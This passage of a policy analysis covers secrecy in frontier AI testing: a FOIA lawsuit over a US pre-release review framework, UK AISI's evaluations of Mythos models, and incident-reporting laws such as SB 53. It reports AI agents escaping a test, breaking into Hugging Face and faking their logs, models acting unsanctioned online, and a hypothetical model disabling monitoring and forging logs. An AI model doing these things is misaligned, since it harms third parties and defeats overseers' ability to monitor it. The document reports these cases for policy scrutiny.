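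The requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, a related programme announced on 14 July under section 2 of the same order. It is a clearinghouse in which the government and companies collect reports of software vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. The White House had not named the companies involved or published the terms on which they joined.

ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to expedite its request and appealed. OSTP asked for the request in another form, and the other two agencies had not acknowledged their requests within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to expedite.

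Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) wrote for the group that it supports rigorous testing of frontier models but does not trust this administration to act in good faith without scrutiny. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds from the request, seeking only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture".

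On the same day, Protect Democracy asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. Judges rarely grant these in FOIA cases, but the group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cited several cases in which they had, because the records concerned a debate that would soon be over, such as one about an impeachment trial or a census. The group wanted the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

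It gave three reasons for urgency. First, Congress had to decide whether to renew legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. These protections were due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Second, new frontier models were appearing every few weeks or months, and each was reviewed under rules the public could not see. Third, an ordinary lawsuit might take so long that its answer would concern models nobody used any more.

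The other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report explaining why its safeguards had failed. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. They had reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and that some 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy contrasted this openness with the government's silence, arguing that safety researchers were designing remedies without knowing whether the government tested for this kind of failure or had requirements that conflicted with their work.

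The comparison has limits, because a report on a past failure reveals less about future tests than a description of the testing process might. But it shows that a company can publish a detailed account of a serious AI security incident within about six weeks, even when the account is embarrassing.

The first release came from OSTP in September and ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in the release except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

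### Sixty pages withheld

In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms the government had given AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that they did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. If that agreement mainly concerned what to search for and when to respond, the government could keep to it and still claim exemptions.

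ONCD sent a Vaughn index with its letter. Since a 1973 appeals court decision, *Vaughn v. Rosen*, agencies have had to list the records they are withholding, describe each one without revealing its secrets, and match it to an exemption. The list helps requesters argue for the release of records that only the government has seen, and helps judges rule on those arguments. ONCD's index gave the public its first official description of the framework document.

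| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Judges in FOIA cases review an agency's refusal afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and require the agency to justify its secrecy, according to a ruling in an unrelated case, published by U.S. Courts. By that standard, some of the government's claims are stronger than others.

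Exemption 5, which covers internal advice and drafts, fits the draft order well. The draft dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version and, according to the index, includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The exemption fits the framework less well, because the White House had called the framework complete and presented it to companies, and courts have generally not let agencies use the protection for internal deliberation to hide rules they have adopted. The government also claims presidential communications privilege, which may give it a better argument.

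The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law that provides the expiring protections, for Exemption 3. The act mainly protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. Officials wrote the framework themselves, so it is hard to see how the act covers all seven pages.

Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government says it derived the names of trusted partners from customer lists that AI companies submitted in confidence, and an AI company would not want its rivals to have such a list. So the exemption probably covers at least some of the 28 messages.

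FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. ONCD said none of the 60 pages contained anything it could release this way. That is hard to accept for the framework, which presumably repeats some of the published executive order. Releasing a sentence that explains participation is voluntary, for example, would be unlikely to endanger anyone.

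The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms, and the only record the government offered on legal authority is the draft order. The agencies therefore identified no later document setting out a legal basis for either programme. They may not need a statute to accept voluntary help from companies, but a legal basis becomes more important if officials decide which businesses can use a product.

### Whether the framework is classified

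The most surprising exemption claimed was Exemption 1, because it applies only to records that an agency has properly classified. When Axios asked about the framework in August, the White House official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Most people took this as an admission that the framework was unclassified, and Protect Democracy based its lawsuit on that reading. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not describe the framework as classified.

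The two positions may be compatible. The official may have been speaking imprecisely about a document that already carried a classification marking. Or the framework may be mostly unclassified but contain a classified passage, such as a threshold. Exemption 1 would then protect that passage, and the government would need other exemptions to withhold the rest.

Officials may also have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it under FOIA, if the government has not already officially released it to the public. The agency must do this document by document, and its head, deputy head or senior classification official must personally take part in or direct the process. If that happened here, a judge could ask who made the decision, when, and what had changed since 3 August.

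Officials presented the framework to a group of companies, and most of the 28 messages were emails to AI laboratories. Unless every recipient had the clearances and secure systems that classified information requires, either the officials mishandled secrets or the records were not classified when they shared them.

The public does not currently know at what level, if any, the government classified this set of rules for voluntary cooperation, and the letter's wording does not make it clear. According to the letter, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Executive Order 13526 has no "grave damage" level, so the phrase could be a careless version of either "serious damage" (Secret) or "exceptionally grave damage" (Top Secret). Such a mistake would not by itself defeat the government's claim, since the government can correct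 it in a sworn statement to the court, and judges usually defer to officials' predictions about national security.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November. Some members of Congress want to replace the arrangement. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian-led body in charge of overseeing frontier models. She argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration in October to require federal safety standards and independent testing.

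A congressional committee could also ask the AI laboratories for the 28 messages, since FOIA exemptions do not bind Congress and the laboratories presumably still have copies. But under Trump's November order on contractors, any laboratory with federal contracts would first have to notify the White House.

### How officials choose trusted partners

The dates in the index show that officials began selecting trusted partners before the framework existed. The earliest message is from 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework. Lutnick's list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 followed a day later, and OpenAI limited its new models to partners the government had vetted. Officials must have used some criteria for these decisions, but they have not published any.

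The reference to customer lists suggests that AI companies submit the names of their customers and officials decide which of them to clear. This would be quick, because the companies already have contracts with these customers, but it would favour organisations that can afford to buy from the leading laboratories. A volunteer who maintains open-source software used by thousands of hospitals may not be a customer of any of these companies, and Protect Democracy notes in its complaint that such developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners.

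According to the complaint, the secrecy affects more than the companies left out. A bank's customers, for example, cannot tell whether the bank's software supplier has had early access. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can qualify, which matters to allies such as Britain that test the same models.

None of this proves favouritism, since officials may have sensibly given priority to companies whose software runs on millions of machines. But Executive Order 14409 creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company that suspects unfair treatment cannot sue under it. Published criteria would at least let the company see whether it met them.

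### What publication would give away

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test questions, which Protect Democracy did not ask for. If the NSA published a set of hacking problems, they would soon appear in models' training data, and a high score would then show only that a model had seen the answers. Some problems may also involve real weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. The stronger argument for secrecy is that a precise threshold could reveal which hacking skills most worry the NSA. Officials could deal with that by publishing a general description, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keeping the scores secret. A developer who knew the exact score could also adjust a model to fall just short of it and avoid review, but this is a weak argument for secrecy while the scheme is voluntary,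 since developers can decline to take part.

The names of trusted partners also deserve some protection, because anyone with early access to a powerful hacking model is a target for thieves. In April, a group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos. Yet Anthropic named eleven of its launch partners that same month, so some of them evidently accept publicity. The government could publish the number of partners and their industries, and let each organisation decide whether to identify itself.

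An attacker would probably gain little from knowing the definition of a covered model, the criteria for choosing partners, the nondisclosure terms or the legal authority for the scheme. Newspapers have already published an outline of the definition, and the people who most need the other details are potential participants. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. However, the government has not published criteria or an application process for a hospital that wants to become a trusted partner.

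## Private access and published findings at Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI, like CAISI, receives models in confidence before their public release. It also publishes much of what it finds, which CAISI reportedly stopped doing in June 2026. But most of the leading models belong to American companies, and in September the White House asked two of those companies to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them.

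### How the institute gets models

Britain launched the institute as the AI Safety Institute at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Companies at the summit, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*.

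Testing has remained voluntary. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked about making tests before release compulsory. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The institute also cannot block a release. In its first policy statement, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it was not a regulator and would not declare any system "safe".

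The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the access that the institute's testers need from a developer and that ordinary customers do not get. They need a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, the ability to turn off other safeguards, and permission to train the model further. They also want to talk to the developer's own testers and see their results. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

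The institute protects developers' secrets by giving each company and each pre-release test a code name. Only staff on a named list can see the material. The institute also keeps secrets from developers by asking for "non-logging guarantees", promises not to record the testers' prompts, because a company that kept the prompts could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

Some findings are awkward to share even with the model's developer. If an intelligence agency's knowledge of a foreign weapons programme shaped a test, for example, explaining the result could reveal that knowledge. The institute wrote that it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might bear on national security.

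The institute also has little time to test a model before its release. Quick automated tests take a few days, but the most thorough ones, with outside experts and human volunteers, can take several weeks. The institute therefore designs its tests and outlines its report before the model arrives, so that it can give the developer its results in time.

### What it publishes and who decides

Under its 2024 policy, the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and aims to publish "a select portion" of its results. It withholds proprietary, sensitive and national security information. However, it has released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, for free, so other testers can use it without seeing the institute's questions.

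The institute has become more open over time. In an early account of safeguards, it reported that users got past them immediately with basic prompts and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods. It did not publish the prompts or name the models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that in May 2024 the institute released partial results for five models from "major labs", which it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Several models answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates, but the institute did not disclose whose models they were.

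In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. The trends report pooled two years of tests and, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, found that the strength of safeguards varied substantially between developers. Pooled figures do not show which developers did badly, which a hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know.

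Ministers also refuse to answer some questions. Asked in January 2026 whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan said that the government did not give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave the same answer in March about Grok, xAI's chatbot (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026). But the government evidently confirms access in some cases, since a minister told the House of Commons in May that the institute had worked with Anthropic on Mythos before its deployment, according to a transcript from Westminster Brief.

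Within those limits, the institute seems to make its own decisions about publication. *Early lessons* mentions no right for developers to approve or edit a public report. An agreement with a particular company could still include one, and a developer that receives results before release can object to them informally. Readers could not tell if the institute softened a report to keep a company cooperative.

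Parliament could ask about this, but its Business and Trade Committee has had trouble getting a meeting. In September 2026, the committee of MPs told the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter that its July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

### The Mythos Preview evaluation

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026. Within about a week, the AI Security Institute published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

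Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many steps. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes an attacker 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

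That comparison answers part of the marketing objection to Mythos, because it sets the model against an older one on the same task. Mythos has a clear but not enormous lead. However, the task was to take over a simulated network, while Bruce Schneier's doubt was about finding unknown flaws in real software.

The model failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the control systems of industrial equipment. The institute warned readers not to find this reassuring, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers and had never really been tested against the industrial ones. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

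Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck as the explanation for the rise from three successes to six. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly succeed three times out of ten. Finishing "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress, since no model had done it before.

The institute also listed ways its networks were easier to attack than real ones. They had no staff trying to stop the attack and lacked common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Senator Warner gave no such details with his remark about classified systems.

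Defenders could act on the post without seeing any exploits. It told organisations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs, and pointed them to a government scheme that helps with the basics. An attacker who read it would not learn which flaws the simulated network contained or what commands the model had used.

One finding could help both attackers and defenders. The institute let Mythos process up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in each attempt. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker could expect more success by spending more on tokens. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), the developer Simon Willison relayed Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. An attacker would first need a model as capable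 as Mythos, however, and Anthropic was restricting access to it.

### Washington asks to go first

By July 2026 the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports. This affected British testers within weeks. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but did not give it to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* finding that similar American organisations had received the model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) notes that this was the first time the company had left the institute out.

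Politico reported on 24 September that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Stan (2026) added in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official had confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

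Anthropic appears to have complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to reach international partners "as quickly as possible". It declined to comment on the request. OpenAI also declined to comment, so its response is less clear. Two days before Politico's story, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get access to test these models, but neither company confirmed this.

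The White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That aim was sensible, as the unauthorised access to Mythos in April showed, but British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and both governments could have tested at once. If an American review first takes up to 30 days and the institute's most thorough tests then take several weeks, a developer in a hurry may release the model before the British have finished.

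The official's account of the policy is also hard to reconcile with events in April, when the institute published results for Mythos Preview while CISA had no access to the model. But the NSA did have access, so US testers may have gone first even then.

The British government said little in public. De Zoete acknowledged that his institute did not have Anthropic's model, and Narayan lobbied the administration privately. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision and that the institute would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Officials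 in Washington have not published the original request, the reasons for dropping it or any promise not to repeat it.

### Openness that others can interrupt

The AI Security Institute continued to publish, and its *Updates on AISI's work* lists two new posts on biology from 26 October. One is about open-weight models of proteins, which anyone can download. The institute can test these models without any company's permission, and the US government has no practical way to withdraw them.

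The Institute can also test a model such as GPT-6 Sol once it is publicly available. Unless the developer helps, however, the model's safeguards will be on, so a low score may reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. The Institute cannot test a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1 at all unless the developer gives it access. Britain's openness is therefore least secure for the models that most worry both governments.

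There is no sign that the institute's publications provoked the American request. Officials cited the security of US systems and the nationality of the companies. Anthropic had benefited from the April evaluation, which supported its claims about Mythos. Nobody yet knows whether a developer would keep cooperating after a report that seriously damaged its sales, since it would lose nothing by stopping.

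### Whether publication has caused harm

Nobody has publicly linked an attack to anything the institute has published. This is limited evidence that its publications are safe, because a criminal who took a useful hint from a government report would have no reason to mention it. One possible source of such a hint is the October post on protein models, which reported that removing dangerous material from a model's training data works as a safeguard but that further training may undo it. That finding could encourage someone trying to misuse such a model, but developers also need to know it, or they will release models relying on a safeguard that may not last.

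The institute's private access has caused more visible trouble. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, examined how evaluators get access to companies' models. It found no common framework for granting or revoking that access, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off safeguards. The institute noticed the actions on 28 July and published a report a week later, conceding that its choices had partly enabled them. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) says the institute's investigations have found no evidence of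 real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported in October that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

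## Laws that require reports to government and to the public

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US testing framework both depend on developers' cooperation, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to report some risk information. Their rules make part of this information public and send the rest only to officials.

California was the first American state to act. Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that the idea is to let companies design their own precautions but require them to disclose evidence about those precautions, which officials can then check. The law covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose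 model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

### What a company must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how the company judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

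California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. Much of what alarmed officials about Mythos therefore falls outside the definition. For example, the definition does not cover a criminal gang that uses a model to find flaws in a bank's software and directs the attack itself, because humans are supervising the model. Developers can cover such attacks in their frameworks, but California does not require them to.

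Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Restricted release to partners, as in Project Glasswing, probably counts as deployment. Giving a model to government testers does not count, because the law exempts access that is mainly for evaluation.

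A California Assembly analysis of the bill noted that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could test very little and still comply, as long as it described its testing honestly. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The company may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The description resembles the index that agencies file in FOIA cases, but no judge examines the redactions unless the attorney general sues. The company need not send the unredacted text to the state, so officials normally see the same redacted version as the public.

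### What only the state receives

Companies send more sensitive reports to the California governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially.

Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. They do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

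All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

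Developers would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the thief had not yet hurt anyone, even though weights are the most useful thing an attacker can take. They also would not have to report discovering that a model is unusually good at hacking. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

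The public cannot get incident reports, internal-use summaries or employees' warnings through a state public-records request. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks of doing so. The provision that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries.

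Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The attorney general must send the same kind of report about employees' warnings. Few companies qualify as large frontier developers, so readers may guess which one a detailed report describes. This gives officials a reason to keep the reports vague.

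### An imagined incident

Suppose that engineers at Larch, a fictional large developer, discover on 1 March 2027 that an unreleased model has switched off a monitoring program during ordinary coding work and forged log entries to hide it. Nobody is hurt. Larch's lawyers conclude that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the company must report it. A rival relies on the same monitoring program.

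| When | The state | The rival | A citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| By 16 March | The date, a short description, why it qualifies, and that it involved internal use | Nothing | Nothing, even on request |
| Next quarterly summary | A summary of any assessment Larch made of the risk | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 January 2028 | An anonymised annual report for the Legislature and governor | The annual report, if published | The annual report, if published |
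| When Larch deploys the model, if it does | Larch's published report, with redactions | The same report | The same report |

The rival could perhaps fix its monitoring within days if it knew about the problem, but the law does not require Cal OES to warn other companies. Larch could warn the rival directly, as a researcher reports a flaw to a software maker. SB 53 neither requires nor forbids this.

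Larch would not have to file an incident report if its lawyers decided that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk. It would still have to send the state its regular summaries and publish a report on deployment, but neither would necessarily mention the incident, so the state might never learn enough to challenge the lawyers' decision.

### The break-in that nobody had to report

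In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local.

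*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. The case for reporting was stronger because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But in July it was unclear whether the agents had hidden their actions, and it was even harder to show that the incident had materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need to investigate before it can answer such questions, when reports are meant to prompt investigations.

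METR and Redwood Research published their analysis 16 days after Snow spoke. They found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This adds to the evidence of deception but does not show whether catastrophic risk increased.

The public still learned a lot because OpenAI chose to publish. But the company also limited the outside investigation. Mission Local reported that the evaluators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The evaluators also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Outsiders therefore know much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers knew.

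California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details about its models' security and risks, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A subpoena can force a company to disclose facts it would rather not volunteer, but officials must first know that something happened.

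In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. In November, his administration recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

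### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but it sets out a way for companies to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties began in August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
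| Reported to officials | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | The same | Serious incidents; safety framework; full report on each model |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
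| Public | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | The same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |

New York's shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the state's definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically, so the Hugging Face break-in would raise the same doubts in each state about whether it qualifies. The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone is injured. A similar break-in would therefore be more likely to qualify there, if the rules covered the model.

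In the EU, the AI Office receives the full model report, while the public may get only a summary. A company can therefore explain a dangerous capability to officials in detail without publishing it. A Californian company, by contrast, can redact such details from the only version it has to produce.

New York's regulator can write more detailed rules and share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version of the law allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

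### Attempts to override state law

President Trump has tried to limit these state laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding to oppose state AI rules he considered excessive. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that two attempts to do so had failed before the White House published a framework for national legislation in March 2026. Mission Local reported in September that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

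Federal agencies may have a less visible way around SB 53. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a testing agreement with a federal agency barred a developer from revealing a result, the developer might argue that it could omit that result from its reports to California. The federal agreements are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether any contains such a term.

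State rules may affect developers well beyond the states that passed them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

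SB 53 covers even models that a company never releases, because its definition depends on the computing used in training. A large developer's framework must address internal use, and the developer must send its summaries to Cal OES and report qualifying incidents. But the public report is due only when the company deploys the model, so a company that keeps a model internal because it is too dangerous to release never has to publish one. The RAISE Act also ties its public reports to deployment.

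The EU's duties generally apply to models that a company places on the European market. An explanatory passage in the AI Act excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service, as long as people's rights are not affected. Lawyers could disagree about whether this exclusion covers an unreleased model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot.

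If Anthropic and OpenAI complied with SB 53, Cal OES may have known about some of the containment problems before Axios did. The public cannot check this because the summaries are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

The summaries may also contain little information. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to assess less when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and no rule sets a minimum for that assessment. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring companies to follow their frameworks, though the companies write these themselves. Arnold and Llerena also think federal officials need this information more than a state agency does, because national security problems are likely to appear first in internal models.

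### Securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their business and main risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can be sued for misleading investors. Rivals, officials and citizens can all read a filing once it is public.

Anthropic's filings in autumn 2026 contained facts that no AI safety law had required it to publish. According to Infobae, the company reported in October that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that the daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. These figures matter for safety because they show how much a model already helps to build its successors. California's November recommendations would make that process more transparent.

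Anthropic's November filing was mainly about money, but it also helps outsiders judge the company's incentives. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had $17 billion in quarterly revenue and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, which gives it a strong reason to keep releasing products. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at that level of revenue.

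Securities law protects investors, so companies must disclose dangers that matter to the value of their shares. A company might not have to disclose that its model can help someone make a virus until that ability threatened to cause a lawsuit or delay a product. Under SB 53, by contrast, a fall in share value does not count as damage. SEC rules bar companies from putting classified information in a registration statement, so a company could not use one to reveal a test result that the government had classified.

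### Employees who warn officials or the press

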